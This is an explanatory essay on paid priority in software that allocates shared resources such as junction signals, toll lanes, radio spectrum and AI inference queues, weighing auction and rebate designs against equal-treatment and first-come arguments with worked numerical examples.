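# Paid Priority in AI Systems That Allocate Shared Public Resources

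## What it means to sell priority when software decides who goes first

Paid priority means that people who pay go ahead of people who do not. Theme parks and ski resorts have sold it for years. It becomes a public question when the scarce resource is a road, a band of radio frequencies or an emergency line. It raises a newer kind of question when a computer program decides who goes first.

Since 2017, Rijswijk, a Dutch town next to The Hague, has used software to decide which direction gets a green light at a junction and for how long. The software works out what is approaching from loops in the road, on-board computers and phone apps. According to the town's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Intelligent Traffic Control System (iVRI) at traffic lights*, a bus ranks above a car, and several cars together may rank above a single truck. The town sets limits in advance, and no official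 approves each decision. The entry's grounds for letting one group go before another are the economy (freight), the surroundings (a residential area or an industrial estate), the form of transport the town prefers, and necessity (an ambulance), and they do not include payment by drivers.

Suppose four cars reach a junction from four sides, and the driver of the last to arrive, who is late for a job interview, could buy the first green light on her phone. The signal controller is an *allocator*, software that follows rules to decide in what order or shares to serve requests for a scarce resource. If it took her money, it would create a *paid tier*, a class of service that puts people who pay ahead of those who do not. The other three drivers would get the *ordinary tier*, the service for people who do not pay for priority. Her *willingness to pay* is the most she would pay to go first. Her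 *delay cost* is the value in money of one more minute of waiting. If she would pay at most $6 to go first, and doing so saves her three minutes, her delay cost is $2.

Both figures depend on how much money she has. A designer can adjust for this with a *welfare weight*, which is how much an extra dollar to a given person counts when an extra dollar to the average person counts as 1. If a poor driver has a weight of 2 and a rich driver has a weight of 0.5, the poor driver's $3 offer outranks the rich driver's $6 offer.

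### Why a place in line is unlike most goods

An allocator with fixed capacity can sell first place only by moving someone else back. Suppose each of the four cars needs the junction to itself for one minute. They wait 0, 1, 2 and 3 minutes, for a total of 6 in any order. If the last driver buys first place, she saves 3 minutes, and each of the three drivers she passes loses 1. For n such requests, the total wait is always n(n − 1)/2 minutes.

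The total wait stays fixed only if all requests take equally long and the allocator wastes no time between them. If one request takes four minutes and the other three take one each, serving the long one first produces waits of 0, 4, 5 and 6 minutes, or 15 in all. Serving it last reduces the total to 6. Putting short requests first therefore saves time, but there is no reason to expect that the people who pay have short requests. An order can also waste time. Lin and Jabari (2020), in *Pay for intersection priority*, report that two earlier teams studying auctions for the right to cross a junction found longer average delays in heavy traffic.

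Where total waiting time is fixed, the order in which people are served determines who waits. It also determines the total value of the time lost, since a minute is worth more to some people than to others. Most of the case for paid priority starts from that fact.

When few people pay for priority, it is easy to overlook that the places they gain equal the places others lose. *Paid Priority in Service Systems* (Frazelle and Katok, 2024) describes how Killington, a ski resort in Vermont, announced a paid express line for its lifts in 2021. Customers revolted before the line had opened, and the resort assured them that the effect on waiting times was "negligible". That may have been true for any one skier, because when a buyer passes sixty people and gains sixty places, each of those people loses only one. But as more skiers buy priority, the rest lose more places, and each new buyer has fewer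 people left to overtake. In Frazelle and Katok's model, a customer therefore buys priority only while the priority queue is shorter than some threshold, which is higher for people who mind waiting more.

The same paper considers an operator who divides part of the fees among the people in the regular queue. Such a *rebate*, money from the paid tier that goes back to the users of the resource, pays people for the time they lose but doesn't shorten their wait.

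### Access, rank and capacity

People use "paying for the road" to describe very different situations. An ordinary toll road charges everyone for access, as does New York's toll on cars entering the busiest part of Manhattan. If such a charge keeps one of the four cars at home, the other three wait 0, 1 and 2 minutes, and the total wait falls from 6 minutes to 3. No car has moved ahead of another, but the driver who stayed home bears a loss that waiting time doesn't measure.

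Selling a faster tier changes the order of the four cars at the junction but not their number, so their total wait remains 6 minutes. Toll money can instead be used to add capacity. With a second crossing and two cars at each, the cars wait 0, 1, 0 and 1 minutes, so the total drops to 2 minutes and everyone still travels.

American roads have both compulsory and optional tolls. The *2024 National Inventory of Specialty Lanes and Roads* (Wood, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) counted 283 general toll roads, turnpikes and bridges, and 68 express or high-occupancy toll lane facilities. The TEXpress Lanes, which lie inside existing highways around Dallas and Fort Worth, are optional. Drivers can use the main lanes for free or pay for lanes that mostly keep moving at 50 miles an hour or faster, according to the Texas transport department's page *Dallas-Fort Worth area toll roads*.

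A toll lane adds capacity if the tolls paid for its construction, and drivers in the free lanes may then gain because some of the traffic moves over. If the state converted a lane that used to be free, the toll only sells priority, and drivers who do not pay have less road than before. The case for reserving even a new lane for paying drivers depends on whether anyone would have built it without the tolls. That case does not extend to a junction, because a driver's payment cannot widen the crossing before the light changes.

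### Equal treatment and need

*Equal treatment* means serving requests without regard to who makes them or what they pay, usually by order of arrival or by lottery. *Need-based priority* means ranking requests by how much harm waiting would do, as hospitals do with emergency patients. Neither lets people pay to go first, so their defenders are often allies. But they would disagree about an ambulance waiting behind the four cars. Strict equal treatment by order of arrival would leave it fifth, while need-based priority would send it through first.

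Priority may even stop traffic that already has the green. *Preemption* means interrupting a user whom the allocator is already serving so that a higher-ranked one can take over. The traffic lights in Oss, another Dutch town, can give emergency vehicles what the Algorithm Register's *(intelligent) Traffic Control Installation* entry calls absolute priority, which cuts off the other directions. Other favored road users get conditional priority, which means the lights accommodate them when possible.

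Giving priority by need, unlike treating everyone equally, requires someone to judge each person's need, and people who gain by exaggerating will exaggerate. Anyone can claim to be late for an interview, though a siren is hard to fake. Lin and Jabari describe the same problem when drivers report how highly they value their time. The controller cannot check the reports, so drivers who inflate them win and honest drivers give up on the system. Charging for priority deters some exaggeration, because the person who exaggerates has to pay for it.

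Removing payment does not by itself produce equality. When a resource is free, or priced below the level that would balance supply and demand, the allocator has to ration it by giving people only a chance at what they ask for, or only part of it. There are many ways to ration. *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) observes that the two most established systems for adaptive traffic lights, SCOOT and SCATS, which together control more than 60,000 junctions, put efficiency first. A few vehicles on a side road can then wait a very long time while the main road flows. Riehl and colleagues judge signals by four standards of fairness, which can recommend different signal timings even though no driver pays under any of them: equal waits for all; the best possible outcome for whoever is worst off; the greatest benefit overall, even if a few suffer for it; and a mixed standard that seeks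 the best average outcome.

### What software changes

People standing in a line can enforce one simple rule, first come, first served. Software can rank every request afresh every few seconds, and it can fold several considerations into one number. The design that Riehl and colleagues propose, and have tested in a simulation of five junctions in the German city of Esslingen, does this with two. It lengthens the green for the busiest direction by an amount proportional to

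α × D − (1 − α) × P

where D is the gap in load between the busiest direction and the least busy, and P is a penalty that grows exponentially with the time that vehicles facing the red have spent waiting. The designer picks α between 0 and 1. At 1 only the load counts; the lower the figure, the more the side road's waiting holds back the main road's green.

There is no money in that formula, but a programmer could add some in a line of code. An allocator might compute for each request

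score = a × need + b × minutes waited + c × dollars offered

and serve the highest score first. With c at zero, money buys nothing. With a and b at zero, the allocator is running an auction. Everything in between is available too, which is why the dispute over paid priority is partly one of degree: how large should c be, and for which resources?

The answer can also be hard to see from outside. People in the slow line at a ski lift can watch the buyers go by, but a driver at a red light cannot tell whether a bus, a long queue on the other road or a two-dollar payment is keeping it red. Sellers of priority do inform their customers. Google's *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API* says that each response from its AI models will indicate which tier served the request. This lets buyers check what they bought, but it does not tell anyone in the ordinary tier who went ahead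 of them, or how often.

### What is in use and what is still a proposal

Tolled lanes are the most familiar working example of paid priority. Wood and colleagues found 50 American facilities whose prices move with real-time demand. In Colorado the toll may change every five to 15 minutes, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Dynamic Tolling to start Nov. 25 on the I-25 South Gap*, and drivers with a toll pass pay the price displayed when they enter. The software sets a price rather than ranking cars, and drivers choose whether to pay it. People still decide how high the toll can go. Benton (2026), in *FY 2026-27 Toll Rate Adjustment Technical Memo*, reports that on one westbound stretch of Interstate 70, express lane speeds fell below 45 miles an hour 8.46% of the time at five in the afternoon, close to the 10% that federal law permits. Staff therefore proposed raising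 the algorithm's maximum toll from $6 to $7.

Radio spectrum has a more elaborate ranking. In the Citizens Broadband Radio Service, a band that federal and commercial users share, automated coordinators keep three classes of user from interfering with each other. Under the FCC's *Promoting Investment in the 3550-3700 MHz Band* (2018), a rule from the US communications regulator, incumbents come first and everyone else must protect them from interference. Holders of priority licenses come second. The regulator auctions these licenses but does not sell the top rank. General users come last and need no such license, but the rule reserves at least 80 of the band's 150 megahertz for them, and they may also use any frequency that the license holders leave idle.

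The free tier served 96.3% of the CBRS band's radios in July 2026, as Neenan (2026) reports in *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says*. Few companies coordinate the band's use. Federated Wireless had about 85% of that market in June 2026, and Google will leave it in June 2027, according to Neenan (2026) in *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says*.

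Companies that run AI models openly sell priority on their own computers. Google charges 75 to 100% more than its standard price for requests that go to what its *Priority inference* page calls "high-criticality" queues. OpenAI advertises speeds up to 2.5 times faster in its *Fast mode*, which was called "Priority processing" until July 30, 2026. The new name no longer suggests a queue with other people in it. Emergency dispatch services, such as Seattle's, have also begun to use AI to support the staff who handle calls, but they rank calls by need.

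Auctions at junctions would let drivers bid for a green light, but as of December 2026 no city appears to run one on a public road. The idea dates back at least to *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014), and new versions keep appearing. Gavric, Stevanovic and Khazanovich (2024), in *Socially Responsible Road Charging for Online Retailers to Support Disadvantaged Urban Communities*, propose selling signal priority to delivery vehicles for a small fee; they simulated the plan at eleven junctions in Chattanooga, Tennessee. Even junctions that schedule automated cars without payment have barely been tested outside the laboratory. For *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026), researchers in Bologna used vehicles a tenth of full size. A system closer to the proposals operates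 in Arlington, Texas, where lights hold the green a few seconds longer for heavy trucks, according to the city's *Arlington Enhances Traffic Flow for Freight with Smart Signal Tech*. Trucks qualify by vehicle type rather than payment, and the cars beside them get the same green.

### Four positions

Views on how much payment should count fall into four broad positions.

1. Allocators should let people pay to go first, because those who offer the most are usually those whom delay costs the most, and the proceeds can go back to everyone as rebates.
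2. Allocators of public resources should treat everyone alike, by order of arrival or by lottery, and depart from this for urgent need if at all, never for money.
3. People should buy priority with *karma credits*, points that start out equal, that users earn by yielding to others and that nobody can trade for money; in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025), drivers who take a highway's priority lane spend such points, and drivers who miss out gain them for another day.
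4. Allocators should sell a paid tier beside a free one, provided that the free one stays good enough for people to rely on.

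## The case for letting people pay to go first

A minute's delay at a junction may barely matter to one driver but cause another to lose a job, and road sensors can't detect the difference. Drivers may exaggerate their urgency if they can claim it for free, so supporters of paid priority want them to back their claims with money. Supporters expect this to help the allocator put the people whom delay hurts most first, and to raise money that can compensate the rest.

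### Four cars, in dollars

Suppose four cars reach a junction together, and each needs it for one minute. Their drivers have delay costs of $10, $3, $2 and $1 a minute. If a lottery sets the order, each driver waits a minute and a half on average, and together they lose an average of 1.5 × (10 + 3 + 2 + 1) = $24. If the allocator serves them in descending order of delay cost, they lose (0 × 10) + (1 × 3) + (2 × 2) + (3 × 1) = $10. The total wait is 6 minutes either way. No other order costs less, because swapping two adjacent drivers saves money whenever the one in front has the lower delay cost.

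To find this order, the allocator asks for bids. It then charges each driver for the delay they cause the drivers behind them, valued at those drivers' bids. The first driver holds up three others for a minute each and pays $3 + $2 + $1 = $6. The second pays $3, the third pays $1 and the last pays nothing.

| Delay cost per minute | Average loss under a lottery | Loss from waiting, highest bid first | Payment | Total cost, no rebate | Total cost, $2.50 rebate each |
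|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $15.00 | $0 | $6 | $6 | $3.50 |
| $3 | $4.50 | $3 | $3 | $6 | $3.50 |
| $2 | $3.00 | $4 | $1 | $5 | $2.50 |
| $1 | $1.50 | $3 | $0 | $3 | $0.50 |
| All four | $24.00 | $10 | $10 | $20 | $10.00 |

If the operator keeps the money, three of the four drivers would have been better off with the lottery. The sale still produces an overall gain, but that gain goes to the first driver and the operator. If the operator shares the $10 equally, all four drivers are better off than with the lottery, by $11.50, $1, 50 cents and $1. The claim that paid priority can benefit everyone therefore depends on the operator sharing the money.

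### Why an honest bid is the best bid

For the driver whose delay cost is $3, each car she passes saves her a minute, worth $3 to her, and adds that car's bid to her payment. She therefore gains by passing the $2 car but not the $10 car. Bidding $11 instead of $3 would put her first and save her another $3 of waiting, but it would raise her payment from $3 to $13. Bidding $1.50 would put her behind the $2 driver, which would lower her payment by $2 but add $3 of waiting. Whatever the other drivers bid, a bid of exactly $3 takes her past every car worth passing and no others, so she doesn't need to guess their bids.

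Economists call this a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment. According to *Game Theoretic Application to Intersection Management* (2023), a review of research on junctions, it removes the incentive to misreport by charging each participant for any distortion they cause.

A poorly designed rebate brings back the incentive to bid dishonestly. If the revenue were shared equally, the $1 driver could bid $1.90. He would still be last and pay nothing, but each of the three drivers ahead of him would pay 90 cents more, and he would collect a quarter of the extra $2.70. To keep drivers bidding honestly, a driver's rebate must not depend on that driver's own bid.

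Chun, Mitra and Mutuswami (2013), in *Reordering an Existing Queue*, point to a rule that meets this condition. It serves people in the cheapest order, returns all the money and leaves nobody worse off than a lottery would. With four cars, each driver gets back half of the total that the other three would have paid if that driver had not been there. The rebates of $2, $2, $2.50 and $3.50 add up to the same $10, and all four drivers do better than under the lottery.

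In *When queueing is better than push and shove*, Gershkov and Schweinzer proved that people who start from a random order, such as one set by lottery, can always move to the most efficient order by paying each other, without anyone expecting to end up worse off. If they start from first come, first served, no scheme can guarantee this.

Suppose a driver with a delay cost of $1 is in front of a driver with a delay cost of $10. If the allocator offered the front driver $5 to swap, he would accept, but a driver in his place with a delay cost of $6 would refuse, even though that swap would also be worth making. The allocator cannot base the offer on the front driver's stated cost, because he would then exaggerate it. To secure every worthwhile swap, it has to pay him the full $10 that the place is worth to the rear driver. For the same reason, it can charge the rear driver only $1, so an outsider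 has to supply the remaining $9.

Chun and colleagues also found that, without an outsider's money, the only voluntary scheme for two people that keeps them honest and ever changes their order is trade at a price fixed in advance. Some worthwhile swaps don't happen under this scheme.

Supporters of paid priority can argue that arriving first at a junction is mostly luck. Over hundreds of trips, a driver is first about as often as last, so it is fairer to compare paid priority with a lottery than with first come, first served. This argument is weaker when people have waited in a queue for months and feel that they own their places.

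### Auctions at the junction

Most engineering proposals assume self-driving cars, because they can book a crossing by radio. In the basic scheme, software at the junction reserves each car a path through particular patches of road at particular moments, in the order requests arrive. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* describes how Schepperle and Böhm replaced that order with an auction in 2007. Their software sold the earliest time slot to one of the cars with no other car in front. The later paper's design considers bids for many patches and moments at once, since giving a slot to a single car can leave usable road empty.

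*Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) lists the rules of one such auction. Bids are sealed, and the winner pays the full bid to the junction's manager, which makes a profit. Bids must exceed a reserve price, which rises with demand and has no ceiling. Unlike the four-car scheme, this auction gives no rebates and rewards drivers for bidding less than going first is worth to them. A driver who values it at $10 but expects the next bid to be $3 should offer just over $3. If that driver guesses too low, someone who values going first less can win. A manager that profits from the auction may also have an incentive to keep the price high.

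*Auction-based autonomous intersection management* (Carlino, Boyles and Stone, 2013) proposes charging winners the second-highest total bid. It also lets drivers contribute to the bid of the car at the head of their lane. In one example, the first driver in a lane bids 30 cents and another behind adds 20, and together they beat a rival lane's 40 cents. They pay 40 cents between them, 24 from the first and 16 from the second. The second driver takes a risk, because new arrivals may outbid her once she reaches the front.

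Carlino and colleagues tested auctions in simulations of 30,000 drivers at a time on maps of four American cities, with mixed results. In San Francisco, auctions cut the average trip from 1,883 seconds under first come, first served to 1,596. In Seattle, they cut it from 4,713 seconds to 2,666, but the average also fell to 2,926 when every driver's bid counted the same, so most of the improvement did not depend on how much drivers bid. In Baton Rouge, auctions made trips longer. Drivers with more to spend gained only a modest advantage. Weighting each trip by the driver's budget lowered the San Francisco auction average by about 3%, to 1,552 seconds.

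The four-car example also assumes that no other cars arrive, but at a real junction they keep coming. *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (Rey, Levin and Dixit, 2020) showed that this undermines the simple payment rule. A high bid puts a driver ahead of cars that are still on their way, but the rule charges only for the delay to cars already there. In the paper's simulation of a million drivers at a four-lane junction, some drivers did better by overbidding.

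The remedy is to add the delay that a driver is expected to cause for later arrivals, which the software estimates from how often cars come and what drivers usually bid. With this added, honest bids were best almost everywhere in the simulation. The calculation took about a hundredth of a second per car when all lanes were equally busy. A more exact version for unequally busy lanes took just under a tenth of a second with four lanes, but more than 1,000 seconds with eight.

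Rey and colleagues assumed that delay costs drivers $5 to $10 an hour, or 0.14 to 0.28 cents a second. Some drivers would pay $10 a minute, which is $600 an hour, but at most junctions on most days, letting cars through in a better order would be worth a few cents at most. Even a small cost or nuisance in running the auction could cancel that gain.

An auction can consider more than payment. Roocroft and Rinaldi (2025) designed one for traffic signals that combines drivers' bids with an official ranking of forms of transport.

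### A market between drivers

Lin and Jabari's proposal of 2020 removes the operator from the transaction, so that drivers who gain time pay the drivers who lose it. Each car reports a delay cost that its occupant set before the trip. In the version for individual cars, the controller keeps a running schedule and at first puts each newcomer last. It then looks for the order that saves the most time, valued at the reported delay costs. Drivers who would cross sooner in the new order pay, drivers who would cross later receive money, and the rest do neither. If the payers' gain is worth G dollars and the others' loss is worth L dollars, the total payment is

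(G + L) / 4

The payers divide this bill in proportion to what each gains, and the recipients divide the money in proportion to what each loses.

Suppose the $10 driver arrives last, behind the $3, $2 and $1 drivers in that order. Going first would save her three minutes, worth $30, and delay the other three by a minute each, worth $6 in all. She pays (30 + 6) / 4 = $9. The others receive $4.50, $3 and $1.50, which is 1.5 times each driver's loss.

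However, the formula does not guarantee full compensation. It starts from a coin toss between the old order and the new one, and splits the gain over that toss equally. If the newcomer's delay cost were $5 a minute, she would save $15 and pay $5.25, less than the $6 the others lost. They would have been better off keeping their places, as one would expect from the result on existing queues.

Lin and Jabari simulated a market between drivers at a single junction, with at least 54,000 arrivals in each test and delay costs averaging €14.10 an hour. Most drivers gained on average compared with first come, first served, and they gained more in heavy traffic and when their delay costs were high. They also ran the same traffic through a second-price auction in which the operator kept the money. Drivers in that auction did worse on average than under first come, first served when traffic was light.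 They gained only in heavy traffic, and always by less than in the market between drivers.

The simulations also tested two ways to cheat. A driver who reported a false delay cost while everyone else was honest tended to end up worse off, but exaggerating always helped when the researchers turned the payments off. A driver who parked at the junction to collect compensation also lost money, because the cars stuck behind him made his side win more often, and the winning side pays. Rey and colleagues point out that this evidence comes from simulation and that Lin and Jabari do not formally prove that honesty is best. The market also worked much less well when fewer cars took part.

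### Priority lanes across a road network

So far the cars at the junction have been a given, but drivers also choose their routes. Li, Skopalik and Uetz (2026), in *Selfish routing games with priority lanes*, a paper for the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, studied a network in which every road has a free lane and a priority lane. Cars in the priority lane go first, so only other priority cars delay them, while cars in the free lane wait for both groups. The authors proved that the right fees lead drivers to spread themselves over the network in the way that minimizes total travel time. The right fee for a road is the delay that one more car would impose on the others there when traffic is at its best level:

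fee = (cars on the road) × (extra delay to each from one more car)

Two roads lead to the same place. The long one always takes 20 minutes. The short one takes 20 minutes on average if everybody uses it and 10 if half do. If drivers choose for themselves, they all take the short road because it is never slower, and the average trip takes 20 minutes. If half of them took each road, the average would fall to 15.

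The formula sets the priority fee on the short road at the value of 10 minutes. Drivers who pay it spend 10 minutes on the road plus money worth another 10 minutes. Drivers who don't pay wait behind everyone who did and take 20 minutes. The long road also takes 20 minutes, so nobody has a reason to switch and traffic stays evenly divided.

In this example the priority lane is voluntary only in a limited sense, because every driver on the short road ends up paying. Each driver's travel time and fee, valued in minutes, still add up to 20 minutes, so the whole saving goes to whoever collects the fees. As with the four cars, the drivers are better off only if they get a rebate or the revenue is spent on something useful to them.

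The theorem's model assumes that all drivers value time equally, so the gain comes from better use of the roads, not from letting the most hurried drivers through as in the four-car example. The model also assumes that delay is linear, meaning each extra car adds the same amount. On real roads, delay tends to rise much faster as traffic nears capacity, and Li and colleagues expect different effects there.

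The fees must also differ from road to road. With a single fee for the whole network, total travel time can in the worst cases be almost a third above the minimum, which is as bad as having no fees at all. Setting separate fees is demanding in practice, because a road authority would first have to know the best traffic level on every road.

### Revenue and urgent days

Waiting is a poor way to ration a road because the time one driver loses is no use to anyone else. A payment only moves money from one person to another, so the operator can return the $10 that the four drivers pay or spend it on the road. Li and colleagues also make a political argument for putting a paid lane beside a free one, which raises money while leaving drivers a choice. Drivers often object to compulsory tolls.

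Supporters also stress that how much a delay matters to the same person changes from day to day. Carlino and colleagues compare a traveler who is late for a flight with one on a routine shopping trip. Neither a lottery nor rules based on vehicle type can account for this difference. A price lets people decide for themselves which trips are urgent, without having to prove it to an official, although how much they can pay also depends on how much money they have.

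Suppose the same person is the $1 driver on nine mornings and the $10 driver on the tenth, and the other three drivers have the remaining costs each time. Under a lottery, her ten trips cost 9 × $1.50 + $15 = $28.50 on average. With paid priority and an equal rebate, they cost 9 × $0.50 + $3.50 = $8. If the operator keeps the money, they cost 9 × $3 + $6 = $33, so she would have been better off with the lottery, even if she highly values being able to pay to go first on the tenth morning.

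### Whether drivers can bid sensibly

Drivers can't work out what a green light is worth while driving toward it, so designers give the task to software. Carlino and colleagues call theirs a "wallet agent". The simplest version bids the same amount at every junction. Another divides the money left in the trip's budget by the number of junctions still to cross, so a driver with $2 and eight junctions to go offers 25 cents at the next one. In Lin and Jabari's market, the occupant only has to state a delay cost before setting off.

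Some payment rules make it easier for software to bid on a driver's behalf. If a driver pays the amount she bids, the software has to predict what others will offer. Under a VCG payment, it needs to know only how much she would pay to avoid delay, and it can use the same figure at every junction. A posted price, such as a lane toll, is simpler still because it requires no bid.

A harder problem, which Carlino and colleagues acknowledge, is that crossing one junction sooner has no obvious relation to the length of the whole trip, since a traffic jam ahead can wipe out the gain. Their budget-dividing wallet also often pays less than it bids, so unspent money builds up and its bids rise toward the end of the trip, even if the driver is in no more of a hurry than before. An auction using these bids would sometimes let a car go first because it was near the end of its trip.

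## The case for treating everyone alike

In the four-car example, an auction with an equal rebate left every driver better off than a lottery. Someone who believes in equal treatment can accept that result and still oppose selling priority. Libraries lend popular books in order of request, and net neutrality rules stop internet providers from selling websites faster delivery, even though some borrowers and websites would pay. Opponents of paid priority worry about the people who can't afford it and about how charging for it affects the service.

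### Paying someone to stand in line

Committees of the US Congress give the public seats at hearings on a first come, first served basis. Lobbyists who don't want to wait hire companies that pay homeless people and others to stand in line for them. Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, uses this trade to argue against selling certain things. *Market Reasoning as Moral Reasoning* (Sandel, 2013) reports that one company charged $50 an hour. When the Supreme Court heard two same-sex marriage cases in 2013, some people queued for five days, and a seat cost about $6,000.

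Sandel's fairness objection is that rich lobbyists take seats that ordinary citizens could have had. He tests it by supposing that the government taxed lobbyists when they hired people to stand in line for them, and spent the money on vouchers that let ordinary citizens do the same. He accepts that this might ease the unfairness.

An equal rebate for drivers at a junction only partly makes up for unequal incomes. Suppose two drivers are equally late for equally important interviews, but one can offer $10 a minute and the other only $2. The rebate gives the poorer driver some cash, but she still crosses later. Vouchers that she could spend only on priority would let her compete. The fairness objection is therefore strong against money prices when incomes are very unequal, but much weaker when people pay from equal budgets.

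Sandel thinks vouchers would not fully solve the problem. If Congress charged $1,000 for a front-row seat to reduce the national debt, many people would object to more than the cost. Sandel calls selling seats corruption, by which he means treating something according to a lower standard than it deserves. It treats Congress as a business, when Congress is supposed to be open to all citizens as equals. He does not insist on queues, and suggests that an online lottery for nontransferable tickets might suit equal citizenship better.

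Whether this objection applies outside Congress depends on what the service is for. It seems plausible for courts and emergency lines, which are partly meant to treat people as equals. It is harder to apply to a green light, which most drivers value only because it gets them somewhere. Sandel says that a bought kidney works as well as a donated one, so opponents of kidney sales need some other reason, and so do opponents of paid green lights.

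Peacock (2023), in *Commodifying the Queue*, concludes that Sandel's corruption objection to paid line-standing at Congress adds little to his fairness objection, though Sandel maintains that the two are independent. Peacock rejects Sandel's account of what is corrupt about the practice and offers another, under which the corruption would disappear if society remedied the inequality behind it. If everyone had the same income, hiring a line-stander might show only that someone cared more about the hearing than about other things the money could buy.

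Another of Sandel's examples is harder to explain by inequality. When some childcare centers in Israel began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. Parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but after the fine was introduced, according to Sandel, they treated it as a fee for extra childcare. This could happen even if all the parents were equally rich. A similar worry about paid priority on the road is that drivers who now let others in out of courtesy would stop doing so.

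### Sharing some goods more equally than money

In 1970 the economist James Tobin gave the name *specific egalitarianism* to the view that a society should share certain goods, such as food and medical care, more equally than it shares income. Someone who holds this view can accept rich people buying larger cars but object to them buying a faster ambulance. It is hard to decide which goods should be shared this way. A road, for example, carries people to hospitals, jobs and golf courses, and the allocator can't easily distinguish these trips.

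A good can be shared equally between rich and poor without giving everyone the same amount. *Paying Vs. Waiting in the Pursuit of Specific Egalitarianism* (2007) considers a policymaker who supplies a good to high-wage and low-wage people through separate outlets, some that charge money and others that make people wait. If the policymaker stocks the outlets in proportion to the number of people at each wage, the two groups buy the same amount on average, and people who value the good more still get more of it. Resale could undo this unless the policymaker makes it costly.

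Many economists would reply to Tobin that it is better to give poor people money and let them decide what to buy. In the CESifo working paper *Markets, Queues, and Taxes*, Ooghe (2019) examined whether queues can help a government redistribute when it can also tax earnings and purchases. Under the paper's benchmark assumptions, introducing a queue is never the best policy. Ooghe takes this to suggest, contrary to Sandel, that people of modest means would be better off with more use of markets and less of queues.

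The assumptions resemble those of a theorem by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025) explains that the theorem applies when people differ only in how much they can earn, and when their choices among goods do not depend on how much they work. Under these conditions, an income tax can do all the redistribution worth doing without wasting anyone's time in a queue.

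People do differ in other ways, of course. Kominers (2026), summarizing a more general version of the theorem, lists three conditions for leaving goods markets alone:

- Getting richer does not change how much of the goods people want.
- Society's wish to help someone depends only on that person's ability to earn.
- Ability to earn has no statistical connection with tastes.

A disability that lowers someone's earnings and makes driving their only way to get around would break the last condition. Ooghe, too, found two promising cases for queues after relaxing the benchmark assumptions. They are differentiated queuing, in which people do not all face the same queue, and paternalism, in which the government does not simply accept people's own preferences.

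The theorem is also hard to apply to traffic lights, because it assumes a government that sets its taxes as well as it can, and the engineers who program the lights do not control the income tax. If a city sells priority and nobody adjusts taxes or pays a rebate, poor drivers lose their places in line and get nothing in return.

### Whether being first gives anyone a claim

People who object to queue-jumping often say that they were there first. John and Millum (2020), in *First Come, First Served?*, argue that arriving first has no moral weight by itself. If a shopper with two items pushes in front of someone with a full cart, the person with the cart will probably be angry. But if the same shopper uses an express checkout and leaves first, nobody feels wronged, although the store has again served a later arrival sooner to save time. Both cases would be wrong if people had a general right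 to be served in order of arrival.

Queuing customs also vary. British passengers expect to board a bus in the order they reached the stop, while in many parts of the United States nobody expects this. John and Millum imagine a government that promises to announce by the end of the week how it will distribute a scarce flu drug. Frightened people who start lining up on Monday do not oblige the government to serve them first.

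John and Millum argue that cutting in line is wrong because it violates a duty of fair play, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls. People who benefit from others' restraint in a shared practice owe them the same restraint in return. At a ticket machine, everyone behind the first person holds back, so nobody has to fight through a crowd. A line-cutter enjoys that order while making the others wait longer. An operator who sets up a queue also takes on an obligation to the people in it to follow its rules.

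This duty is of limited use against paid priority. The express checkout is acceptable because it is part of the store's rules, and a city can make a paid lane part of its rules too. The duty applies where the existing system is fair enough, and it mainly protects people who are already waiting. Drivers wait at a junction for only minutes, so a city could announce a paid tier for next month without breaking a promise to anyone in line. People who have spent years on a public housing list would have a much stronger complaint about such a change. For a junction, defenders of equal treatment have to show that first come, first served is a better rule than paid priority.

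John and Millum give several reasons to serve people first come, first served when they have similar claims. The operator can start serving at once, without first finding and comparing everyone who might want the good. The rule leaves no room for favoritism, such as a doctor giving a golfing friend an early appointment. It also spreads waiting evenly. In one of their examples, two patients a day join a list for an organ transplant, and one organ a day becomes available. The first six patients wait 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 days. If the third day's organ instead went to a patient who joined that day, and the patient next in line waited until the fifth day, the waits would be less even, at 0, 1, 3, 2, 0 and 3 days.

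The waits total 9 days and average 1.5 in both cases, but the squared differences from that average add up to 5.5 when patients go in order and 9.5 when they do not. In 1962, the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman proved in general that, among orders with the same total wait, first come, first served spreads the waiting most evenly. It is therefore more equal than a lottery or an auction.

Equal waits burden people equally only if each day or minute of waiting harms everyone by the same amount. John and Millum state this condition explicitly, and supporters of paid priority dispute that it holds. If a minute of delay costs one driver $10 and another $1, the same wait costs the first driver ten times as much. The argument for first come, first served is therefore strongest where delay costs are similar or the allocator cannot reliably learn them.

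Making everyone wait in the same line can also show respect. John and Millum cite the geographer Stuart Corbridge, who saw poor women in rural eastern India wait outside government offices for hours, and sometimes days, while local political bosses walked straight in. The bosses got in through status rather than by paying a fee, and a published price open to anyone is at least less arbitrary. But charging for priority may show much the same disrespect if the same poor people always wait while the same rich people go first.

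### Queues and lotteries

Many philosophers think that people with equal claims should get equal chances, and that only a lottery provides equal chances. Some also object that queues favor people who are richer, healthier or better connected, because those people hear about the queue earlier and reach it faster.

John and Millum reply that a coin toss is fair for two reasons, which can also apply to a queue. The person running the process has no reason to expect one candidate to win over another, and no fixed trait of the candidates decides the result. Alphabetical order fails the second condition, since Andrea would always beat Bathsheba. But if hospital patients press a bedside button when they want non-urgent help, and nurses come in the order of the calls, each patient has a fair chance of being early. Lotteries also have weaknesses. Wealthy Americans who need a transplant, for example,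 can join waiting lists in several places, which gives them extra chances at a matching organ.

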